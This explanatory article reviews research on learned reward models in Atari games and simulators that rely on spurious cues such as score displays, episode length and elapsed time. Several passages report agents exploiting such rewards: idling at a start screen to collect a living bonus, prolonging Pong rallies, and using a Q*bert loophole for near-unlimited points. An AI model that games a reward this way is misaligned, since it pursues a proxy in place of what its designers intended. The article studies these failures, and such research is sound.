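# Learned reward models that rely on score displays, elapsed time and other spurious cues

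## How reward models are learned and how a spurious cue gets in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of a game or simulator and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. It then receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward. In an Atari video game, the points can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where any formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings.

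When there is no formula for the reward, a reward model can take its place. This is a neural network that learns from human judgements or demonstrations to give a numerical reward to states or actions, and the agent then trains on its output. The network learns only from examples, and in those examples good behaviour occurs alongside other things. When somebody plays an Atari game well, the score on the screen rises, and in many games the episode also lasts longer. Such a spurious cue is often enough for a network to predict which behaviour people will prefer. Researchers have found reward models that rely on score displays, episode length and the speed of a robot's joint. They mostly studied games and simulators because the software supplies the true reward (the one the designer has in mind), so they could measure how much the learned reward differed from it.

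### Three training signals

The simplest way to train a reward model is regression on rewards that are already known. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) recorded each step of an expert policy's play with the game's reward for it, then trained a network to predict that reward. The method has no practical use, since anyone who has the true reward doesn't need a model of it, but it tests reward learning under favourable conditions. Because the labels contain no human error or bias, neither can explain a spurious cue that the model learns.

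When people do the judging, they usually compare examples of behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The program discarded pairs that could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The agent kept training meanwhile, so new clips showed its current behaviour. Other researchers collect all the labels beforehand and then freeze the reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on as many as 52,326 comparisons and then trained a policy for a million steps without collecting any more. Their labels were synthetic,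 generated by a program that preferred whichever trajectory (a recorded run of behaviour) had the higher true reward.

To get from comparisons to a reward, both groups used the Bradley-Terry model. Let R_A be the sum of the model's rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

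Only the difference between the sums matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a game. Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small:

loss = −Σ ( μ_A · log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B · log P(B preferred to A) )

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; for a tie, each is one half. A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the loss if it is correct and a great deal if it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

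The same formula works with demonstrations if somebody ranks them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, took recordings ordered from worst to best, cut random pieces out of them (50 steps long in the robot tasks), and labelled each pair of pieces by the rank of the recordings they came from. The labels are noisy because a piece of the better recording can be worse than the piece it is paired with, but the method produced 5,000 training pairs from as few as nine demonstrations. According to the paper, one advantage of ranking is that it helps to "identify features that are correlated with rankings", but a spurious cue only has to correlate with the rankings to be learned too.

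A reward can also be learned without a ranking, by contrasting demonstrations with the agent's own behaviour. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a classifier to tell the expert's states and actions from the agent's, and trained the policy to make the two hard to tell apart, alternating small steps of each. The classifier's output serves as the reward. If D is the probability it gives that a state and action came from the expert, one common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is high when the classifier rates the agent's behaviour as likely to be the expert's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared this choice with several others in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* Any difference between the expert's recordings and the agent's helps the classifier, including differences unrelated to the task.

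### Two features that rise together

A model with two weights can show how the cue gets in. Suppose the reward is w_x times the agent's progress in the task plus w_z times the change in the displayed score, and progress equals score change in every training clip. Both total 3 in clip A and 1 in clip B. If w_x + w_z = 1, the total reward is 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, however the weight is divided between the two features. The difference is 2, so the model predicts a preference for A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88.

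In clip C, which is unlike anything in the training data, the score changes by 5 but the agent makes no progress.

| w_x (progress) | w_z (score) | P(A preferred to B) | Loss if the label is A | Reward for clip C | Loss if a labeller prefers B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 5 | 4.02 |

The three models are indistinguishable on the training pair. Neither a million more clips in which score and progress agree nor a held-out test set of similar clips would separate them. A single comparison between B and C would separate them, as the last column shows, because a labeller who cares about progress prefers B, and the score-reading model gives that answer a probability of about 2 percent.

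The two features differ by the same amount between the clips, so each label moves both weights equally, and plain gradient descent leaves the gap between w_x and w_z at its random starting value. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, makes the result less arbitrary but no better. It favours the middle row, where the score gets half the credit, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². Christiano and colleagues and Tien and colleagues both used penalties of this sort, which are an ordinary precaution against overfitting. The arithmetic is less transparent in a large network, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation in general terms. Two settings of the parameters do well on the training data but differ elsewhere, and which one training reaches depends on the random start and on which patterns the network learns most readily.

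Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward remains undetermined even with infinite data, and when that matters. This kind of ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result in its intended use, such as the same best policy. By that standard, all three rows of the table are equally good in a game where only progress can change the score. If some trick can raise the score without progress, they are no longer equally good. When w_z exceeds 0.6, clip C gets a higher reward than clip A, the better of the two training clips, and training pushes the policy towards the trick.

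Even a strict accuracy test may not rule this out. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. But for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be large. In the two-feature game, if clips like C are rare enough in the test data, getting them wrong barely raises the test error of the model in the bottom row.

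Spurious cues get in partly because a preference label records that A is better than B but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) identifies this problem in robot tasks and addresses it by having labellers add a short reason in words.

### Causal confusion

The term "causal confusion", meaning a model's reliance on correlates instead of causes, comes from imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions directly, without a reward model. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated it with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network's input includes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other network's input has the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without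 the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light stays off until somebody brakes. A later paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), restates the example with a hidden common cause, a hazard on the road that produces both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues treated worse results from more information as a symptom of reliance on a spurious cue, and they produced this symptom on purpose. They printed the expert's previous action as a small number in the corner of Atari screens, then trained one network on these screens and another on the originals. In Pong, the network trained with the number predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a driving simulator built on a commercial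 video game. A network that received the car's past positions had a better validation score than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, lower being better), but it drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often.

Researchers still disagree about what to call these failures. Some attribute them to covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike the training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports the dispute and describes the problem as unsolved under either name, because nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

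Michaud and colleagues adapted the brake light example to reward learning. A reward model trained on the same driving may give positive reward to braking while the indicator is on. The light accompanies good driving, but it is not why the driver brakes. A network that copies actions merely fails to brake while the light is off, whereas an agent trained on the faulty reward can press the brake on an empty road, which turns on the light and earns the reward.

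Tien and colleagues drew the general structure as a causal graph. Causal features, x, determine the true reward. Distractor features, z, have no influence on it but may correlate with x, because of a common cause or the way the data was collected. The preference label depends on the true rewards of two trajectories and on η, the labeler's noise and bias. A second version adds features u, which affect the true reward but which the model cannot observe, such as the food on a feeding robot's spoon. The reward must be learned from x, z and the labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a similar graph for reward models that judge the output of language models, with response length as one of the distractors.

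Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification as learning a reward that has low test error but produces a policy that performs poorly by the true reward. This definition concerns results, while causal confusion concerns how a model computes reward, so either can occur without the other. A model that relies on the displayed score does no harm if the policy never reaches a state where the score stops tracking progress. A reward can also go wrong without a distractor, as when the feeding robot's model used a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, in the wrong form. To establish misidentification, the researchers first checked that the model ranked unseen pairs correctly and that the policy trained on it did badly by the true reward. They then checked that the model rated this policy above one trained on the true reward. Without that last check, the policy might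 have done badly because reinforcement learning failed to find the behavior the model rewarded.

### Wrong labels and goal misgeneralization

Every label in the two-feature example is correct, so the problem differs from faulty feedback, where the recorded preferences depart from what is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey that treats the two separately, gives an example of faulty feedback. An evaluator always sees that actions of type A are worth 1. The same evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 60 percent, where the evaluator overlooks what they achieve. Comparisons then favour A most of the time, although B is worth more on average, and a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would be wrong. More careful evaluators would help in this case, but not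 when a model cannot tell progress from score.

Goal misgeneralization is the other related problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The coin coincided with the right-hand wall much as progress coincides with score, but here the reward was correct and the confusion arose in the policy.

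The two failures can look alike on video, but they differ in the reward that the bad behaviour receives during training, or would receive if somebody computed it. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing for doing so. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner from one coloured sphere to the next. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following even though it could observe its reward falling further below zero. Under reward misidentification, the reward model gives the bad behaviour a high reward, so a policy that pursues it is doing what it was trained to do. A project can have both problems, since a policy may learn the wrong goal even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

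### Atari frames and saliency maps

Most of the game experiments use an input format that dates back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A program converts each colour frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four frames. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network can infer motion from several consecutive frames but not from a single one.

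Michaud and colleagues borrowed two techniques from research on policies and image classifiers to find out which parts of such an input a reward model uses. A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the predicted reward responds to a tiny change in each number in the input. It works best where each number is meaningful on its own, such as a robot's joint angles.

To make an occlusion map, a program blurs each region of the image in turn and records how much the predicted reward changes. Blurring removes the exact position of objects and their movement between frames, so the map highlights the regions where the model depends on those details. In Breakout the map usually highlighted the ball, and in Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display.

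## Score displays in Atari games and how they are masked

Michaud and colleagues trained reward models for Breakout and Seaquest. Both games display a running score, but the two models depended on different parts of the screen. The true reward was 1 at each step where the player scored and 0 at every other step. Each model was a convolutional network trained to predict this reward from the stack of four frames that followed the agent's action. It did not receive the action or the previous stack.

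In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A designer would want the reward model to depend on the ball, because the player cannot score while the ball is far from the bricks and is about to score when it is close and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the player earns rewards by killing sharks and bringing swimmers to the surface, as *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes. The reward model could have used the sharks and the submarine, but it relied on the score display.

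### One step of delay

This happens because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The table shows the score in each of the network's four input frames, from oldest to newest, as the player scores a single point.

| Step | True reward | Score shown in Seaquest | Score shown in Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the point | 0 | old, old, old, old | old, old, old, old |
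| Point scored | 1 | old, old, old, new | old, old, old, old |
| One step later | 0 | old, old, new, new | old, old, old, new |

In Seaquest, the score area changes between the two newest frames exactly when the reward is 1. A filter in the network's first layer can detect this change by subtracting one frame from the other, so the network can predict the reward without recognizing individual digits. It can also distinguish a new point from one scored earlier, because a step later the change is between older frames in the stack.

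The same filter would fail in Breakout. When the player scores, all four frames still show the old number, and by the time the digits change the reward is back at 0. A model that gave reward for changing digits would therefore miss each real reward and then predict one that wasn't there. Regression pushed the Breakout model towards using the ball instead, so a researcher who tested the method only on Breakout would have had no hint of the problem. If the display had updated one step sooner, the same training might well have produced a model that ignored the ball.

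To check what the maps suggested, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from both games and ran the existing reward models on the altered frames. The Breakout model still output 0 or 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier. Some of that noise may have come from the missing information, and some from the altered score area, which looked unlike anything in the training data. Either way, the Seaquest model depended on that part of the screen.

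### Returns with and without the score

The researchers then trained policies for 10 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Some policies received the true reward, and others received a reward learned by a model trained with the score visible. The figures are returns measured by the true reward, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

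| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest return fell from 712 to 540 when the score was removed, but this is not clear evidence that the reward model's reliance on the score hurt the policy. The return fell further in Breakout, by 37 percent against 24 percent in Seaquest, although the Breakout model's predictions had not changed. Policies trained on the true reward, without a reward model, also did worse, by 28 percent in Breakout and 47 percent in Seaquest. Removing the score from the game also removes it from the policy's input, which may have contributed to these drops. Chance may also have played a part, because the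 table has only one number for each condition and no measure of spread.

Once the score was masked, the ratio rose from 41 to 58 percent in Seaquest and slipped from 39 to 35 percent in Breakout. These ratios allow for the drop in the true-reward runs, and they do not fit the explanation that reliance on the score caused the damage. If it had, the ratio should have fallen in Seaquest and stayed about the same in Breakout.

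The 41 percent also does not measure harm from the cue. The displayed score changes whenever the player earns points, so a reward model that depends on it should predict the reward well while the score is visible. Yet the policy trained on that model did about as well, relative to the true reward, as the Breakout policy whose reward model followed the ball. Something the two reward models had in common, such as small prediction errors, probably held both policies back.

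Isolating the harm of relying on the score would require a Seaquest model trained with the score hidden from the start. If policies trained on that model beat policies trained on the existing one, with the score hidden from both, the difference would measure the harm. Michaud and colleagues concluded from their table only that even the noisy Seaquest reward could train a better-than-random policy, so a large change in a model's output need not ruin the policy.

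In ordinary play, the agent can raise the displayed score only by earning points. This makes the score an unusual spurious cue, more likely to mislead the researcher than the agent. A reward-learning method may seem to have learned what good play looks like when it has only learned to detect a change in a few pixels. It would then fail on a task that has no scoreboard, such as cleaning a table. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommended removing the score when testing reward learning in Atari.

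The score display also changes when a new game begins and the score returns to zero. A reward model that responds to any change in the digits might reward this reset, and an agent could then collect that reward by losing its last life. The experiment did not test this.

### Regression and preferences

Michaud and colleagues trained these models by regression on the true reward, without comparisons of clips by people or programs. Their result shows that a network will use the score when the score predicts the reward at each step, but it does not show how much a network trained on preferences would rely on it.

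The one-step delay would probably give less protection under preference training. A preference label applies to a whole clip, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the sum of the rewards in it. Christiano and colleagues used Atari clips of 25 steps. If the display lags by one step, a point still appears within the same clip unless the player scores it on the last step, which happens for one point in 25 on average. A preference-trained model could therefore learn to count changes in the digits, which would give nearly the right total in both Breakout and Seaquest.

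Reward models trained on ranked recordings can also learn to rely on the displayed score. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues, who developed the T-REX method, chose pairs of clips in which the clip from the better recording started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Because the better clip comes from a higher-scoring game, at the same point or later, its displayed score is usually higher throughout. A model could rank most of these pairs correctly by giving more reward to frames whose displayed score has more digits. Brown and colleagues hid the score because they worried that the network would only "recognize, say, the number of significant digits".

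Christiano and colleagues compared learning from preferences with regression on Atari, hiding the score in both cases. In the regression variant, a program supplied the true total reward of each clip and the network learned to predict it. The two versions performed quite differently from game to game, and neither was consistently better, so the Seaquest result may not carry over to preferences. Because the score was hidden, the comparison does not show how much either version would have used a visible one.

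A direct test would be to train the same preference-based model twice, with the score visible and then hidden. None of the main preference-based Atari studies from 2017 to 2019 includes this comparison, because the score was hidden before the experiments began.

### What researchers masked

Christiano and colleagues replaced the score area with a constant black background in all seven of their games because, they wrote, the display "in theory could be used to trivially infer the reward". They wanted the model to work from the events of the game instead. They did this as a precaution and did not report a failure that prompted it.

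They also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game, because both closely track the score. In Beam Rider, shooting an enemy ship is good play and lowers the count. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), points in Enduro build up at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer comes close to displaying the reward for each step.

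Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using both human demonstrations and preference labels, and blacked out the score for the same reason. Brown and colleagues hid the number of lives as well as the score in every game, and added game-specific masks for other displays.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Score, enemy ship count | Score | Score, lives, enemy ship count, sector number |
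| Enduro | Score, speedometer | Score | Score, lives, bottom half of the dashboard |
| Seaquest | Score | Score | Score, lives, diver count, oxygen meter |
| Hero | Not used | Score | Score, lives, power level, inventory |
| Breakout, Pong, Q*bert | Score | Score | Score, lives |

The studies also differ in which network's input they masked. Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model and the policy the same images. Brown and colleagues describe their masks as part of learning and predicting rewards. If a mask covers only the reward model's input, the policy can still use displays that help it play, such as an oxygen meter, but the reward cannot depend on them.

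Instructions to contractors can serve a similar purpose. Christiano and colleagues told theirs to judge only what happened within the clip, and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. If contractors follow this rule, the number of lives shown at the start of a clip does not affect the label, so using it would do little to help the model predict labels. The rule does not prevent the model from relying on changes in the score during a clip, because the events that raise the score are the ones contractors should reward.

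Reward learning worked in many games with these masks in place. Using 3,300 synthetic comparison labels, Christiano and colleagues matched or nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in Beam Rider and Pong, but they never did so in Breakout or Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues trained policies that beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Enduro, the policy averaged 586.8 points, while the best demonstration scored 84. Networks can evidently learn a useful reward without seeing the score, but the effect of the masks is unknown because there are no unmasked runs for comparison.

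The maps that Brown and colleagues made of their Seaquest model come closest to such a comparison. These are also occlusion maps, but they were made by covering parts of the image with a small patch of background colour instead of blurring them. With the score, lives and meters hidden, the model depended mainly on nearby enemies and the submarine. This is the intended effect of a mask, and the Seaquest model of Michaud and colleagues, by contrast, depended on the score. The two models also differed in their training signal and in the quality of the play they learned from, so the mask may not account for the whole difference.

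Masking the score can raise a reward model's loss on its training labels. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found a loss more than four times the lowest that any model could reach, given how many of the labels were ties. Two nearly identical clips of driving can differ by a single point, and the program that supplied the synthetic labels always preferred the one with the extra point. The model learned important events, such as crashes, but not these fine distinctions, and the agent trained on it played well. A model that could see the score could probably have told those clips apart by counting changes in the digits, which would have lowered its loss but made it depend less on the driving.

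### A mismatch between two masks

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that a mask can itself become a cue. Their policy learned from recordings of an expert game tester and from the agent's own play. At one point the score mask was slightly misaligned between the two sets of frames, and the agent's scores dropped to zero in the games that relied heavily on demonstrations.

Their report does not list the games affected, but elsewhere it identifies four games that depended most on demonstrations. With the full set of labels, including some generated from the demonstrations, agents averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, 52,000 in Private Eye and 14,000 in Q*bert. The researchers tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularization (penalties against overfitting), but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

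The failure was in the policy learner, DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), not the reward model. DQfD estimates the value of each action in each situation. On the expert's frames only, an extra loss term pushes the value of the expert's action above the values of the others. If the black rectangle is slightly different in those frames, the network can associate the expert's actions with that rectangle, and what it learned from the demonstrations no longer applies when the agent plays for itself. This explanation is likely, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test it.

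This kind of mismatch is easy to produce. A full frame in the Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari emulator used in these studies, is 210 by 160 pixels, according to Farama, the foundation that maintains it. When the frame is shrunk to 84 by 84, each pixel covers two and a half rows and almost two columns of the original. A mask applied before shrinking can therefore have a blurred edge, while one applied afterwards has a sharp edge, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

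The reward model could have been vulnerable too. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues generated extra preference labels by pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip from a demonstration and marking the demonstration as better. With mismatched masks, the reward model could have predicted every one of these labels from the edge of the rectangle alone. Ibarz and colleagues do not report that this happened.

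### What a mask requires and what it leaves visible

To mask a cue, a designer has to know that it exists and where it is. Masking suits Atari games because most of their displays stay in a fixed place. The toolkit seals (*Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*), which adapts standard games and simulators for testing reward learning, includes a function that blacks out rectangles in each frame. The user supplies the coordinates for each game. The code rejects a rectangle with limits in the wrong order, but it cannot check whether the rectangle covers the score. Its "x" range also selects rows of the image, where many users would expect columns, so a careless user could cover part of the playing field and leave the score in view.

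Pixel masks work only on images. The emulator can instead give an agent the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which also contain the score because the console needs it to draw the display. To mask the score there, a designer would have to find out which bytes hold it. When inputs have meaningful names, as in robot tasks, software can help choose which ones to mask. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to decide which inputs are irrelevant, and tests the result against a known correct mask because the language model can choose wrongly.

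Even careful masking can leave a related cue visible, as Brown and colleagues' Enduro model shows. They covered the bottom half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race, but the odometer remained visible. Their maps show that the predicted reward depended partly on the odometer in both the highest-rated and lowest-rated frames. A car that travels further has usually been driven better, so the odometer can stand in for the score much as the speedometer can. The policy still scored far above the demonstrations. The odometer may have done no harm, or the model may have relied more on the cars and the road, which the maps also highlighted.

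In Breakout, the wall of bricks also indicates the score, since each missing brick represents points already earned. Masking the bricks would remove an essential part of the game. Brown and colleagues found that their Breakout model depended mostly on the remaining bricks and less on the ball and paddle. It gave its lowest reward to a frame with the wall intact and its highest to one with many bricks gone. Michaud and colleagues' regression model followed the ball instead. The difference makes sense given the training signals. The regression model had to predict the reward at each step, so it needed to detect when the ball hit a brick, while Brown and colleagues' model had to tell better recordings from worse ones and could use the running total.

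Relying on the bricks worked well. The agent averaged 221.3 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, because the only way to reduce the number of bricks is to break them. A visible tally like this is a problem only if the agent can change it without doing the task.

Masks can also remove information that a good judge would use, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Christiano and colleagues left the meter visible and told their contractors that running out of air was very bad. Brown and colleagues covered it, which makes it harder for a reward model to distinguish a submarine that is about to run out of air from one that has just refilled. Masking the score does not have this drawback, because a display of points already earned adds nothing to a judgement of the play itself. For meters and counters, the designer has to weigh the risk of a shortcut against the loss of a causal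 feature, and none of these studies measured that trade-off.

### Current software

With current reward learning tools, users decide whether to mask the score. According to the description of seals, its adapted Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still show the score. A user who wants to hide it has to add the masking function.

imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial for an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, had no score mask in its code as of June 2026. It trains a reward model on synthetic preferences in the game Asteroids. The code imports a function from the same seals module that contains the mask, but uses it only to hide the ends of episodes. Comments in the code point out what to change for serious training, including longer episodes and larger batches, and give no advice about the score.

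The tutorial trains a reward model on preferences without masking the score, but the run is far too small to show whether the model used it. The run collects 15 comparisons of ten-step clips, and at the end the model agrees with 47 percent of them, about what guessing would achieve. Scaling up the code as written would produce a reward model trained with the score visible.

Image preprocessing can also remove the score unintentionally, as it did for most games in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*. Two studies of the same game can therefore differ in whether the network receives the score, even if neither team decided whether to include it.

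## Episode length and elapsed time as cues

A designer can black out a score display but cannot remove episode length this way, because it is not in the image. Length affects the reward model because the Bradley-Terry formula adds up a reward for every step, so a longer trajectory has more terms in its sum. A model can therefore fit many preference labels without using anything on the screen.

### A reward that never changes

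Suppose that in each training pair the better trajectory lasts 1,000 steps and the worse one 400, as might happen in a game where good players survive longer. Let the model give a reward of 0.01 at every step, whatever the agent does. The totals are 10 and 4, so the predicted probability that the longer trajectory is preferred is

1 / (1 + exp(−(10 − 4))) ≈ 0.998

The loss on such a label is about 0.0025. This model contains no information about the game, yet its training loss is close to zero. If better trajectories are shorter, as when a robot must escape a maze, a constant of −0.01 works just as well.

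Clips of equal length remove this shortcut. With two 25-step clips, the constant adds 0.25 to each sum, so the difference is zero and the prediction is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues used equal-length clips within each task, and T-REX cut equal-length pieces for every game except Enduro. The training pairs for Enduro were thinned-out recordings of whole games, so a constant cancels only if the two games lasted equally long.

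The cancellation has a drawback, because labels on equal-length clips cannot determine the constant either. If a reward r fits them, r + 0.01 fits them equally well. The difference matters once a policy trains on the reward and episodes can end at different times. Suppose one policy finishes a task in 200 steps and earns 10 under r, while another runs for 2,000 steps and earns 5. Under r + 0.01 the totals become 12 and 25, so training now favours the slower policy.

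In practice the constant depends on how the researchers rescale the model's output. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to a mean of zero. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed T-REX's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They did this to avoid problems of scale, but it also makes every reward positive. Raw outputs of 0 and −1 become 0.5 and 0.27, so the agent gets a positive reward for each step it stays in the game.

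### Pairs in which the better clip starts later

A learned reward can grow with time even when the clips being compared are equally long. In most of T-REX's Atari training pairs, the better clip never starts earlier than the worse one, so a reward that grows with time would never rank the worse clip higher in those pairs. This follows from the sampling rule, though the derivation is not in the T-REX paper.

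Let the reward at step t of a game be a · t, where a is a small positive number. A clip of L steps that starts at step s then has the total

a · (s · L + L(L − 1)/2)

The second term is the same for both clips in a pair, so the difference between the totals is a · L · (s_better − s_worse). Under the sampling rule this is never negative. It is zero only if both clips start at the same step, and in every other pair a reward that only tracks time ranks the better clip higher. With a = 0.001, clips of 50 steps and a gap of 100 steps between the starts, the difference is 5 and the predicted probability is 0.993.

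Brown and colleagues adopted the rule because it gave better results than random pairs. They suggested this was likely because it removes pairs that compare a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, which are often mislabeled, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. That is a sensible aim in games with levels to clear, but a reward that rises with time would fit the training pairs just as well as one that rises with progress.

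The network's input was four frames with no clock, so it could track time only through something visible that changes as a game goes on. In Q*bert, for example, the stairs have a different colour on the second level, and the frame with the highest predicted reward came from that level. An agent reaches the second level only by completing the first, so the colour is a sign of good play as well as of a late stage in the game. Held-out pairs drawn without the rule, including some where the worse clip starts later, would help to separate skill from elapsed time.

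Brown and colleagues plotted the predicted return of whole episodes against the true score and found accurate extrapolation in five of eight games. But predicted return is a sum over the episode, so wherever better episodes last longer, even a constant positive reward would produce a rising plot. The check therefore does not distinguish a reward that tracks performance from one that only reflects episode length.

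### Long games in Pong

Brown and colleagues reported a preference for longer episodes in Pong. The game ends when one side has 21 points, and the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's. All twelve of their demonstrations were losses, with an average return of −15.6 and a best of −6. A narrow loss usually takes longer than a heavy one because the two sides play more points, so the longer demonstrations were probably the better ones.

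The relation reverses for a strong player, who can win 21 to 0 in a short game, but no demonstration showed this. According to the paper, the learned reward overfitted to the poor demonstrations and favoured longer games without a significant win or loss. The policy trained on it had an average return of −2.0, which is better than any demonstration, so Pong counts as a success by that measure. For comparison, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues, which kept receiving new synthetic labels during training, reached 19.

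Christiano and colleagues also saw endless rallies in Pong, after training a reward model only on labels from the start of a run.

### A plain living bonus as a control

To find out how much of the reward learned by their method D-REX is a bonus for staying alive, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained an agent on that bonus alone. D-REX needs no human rankings. It trains a network to copy the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random a certain fraction of the time, and ranks the resulting recordings higher the less randomness they contain. The rest of the method follows T-REX, including the sigmoid and the rule about starting times.

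The D-REX paper raises the concern that the sigmoid might account for its results, since Atari players generally have to stay alive to score. As a control, it therefore includes PPO agents trained in the same set-up with a reward of +1 at every step. The last column of the table gives the control's score divided by D-REX's.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
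| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 77% |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 73% |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | n/a |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 56% |

The living bonus failed in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX learned to play both games, so its learned reward must contain more than a living bonus. In Pong, the living bonus did better than D-REX's learned reward.

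Results from the other games support the method less strongly. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent with no demonstrations and no learned reward beat the best demonstration and collected about three quarters of D-REX's score. Beating the demonstrator is the usual evidence that a reward model has learned the demonstrator's intention, but it is weak evidence in these games. The Q*bert result is also doubtful because the D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

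Brown and colleagues found that the D-REX reward at first often included a living bonus, a small positive amount just for staying alive, and that some agents sat at the start screen collecting "a nearly indefinite stream of small rewards". To prevent this, they added four recordings per game, each 500 steps long, in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below all the others. These comparisons support a reward for action and progress, but not a constant reward. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in a very risky environment.

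### A policy that does nothing

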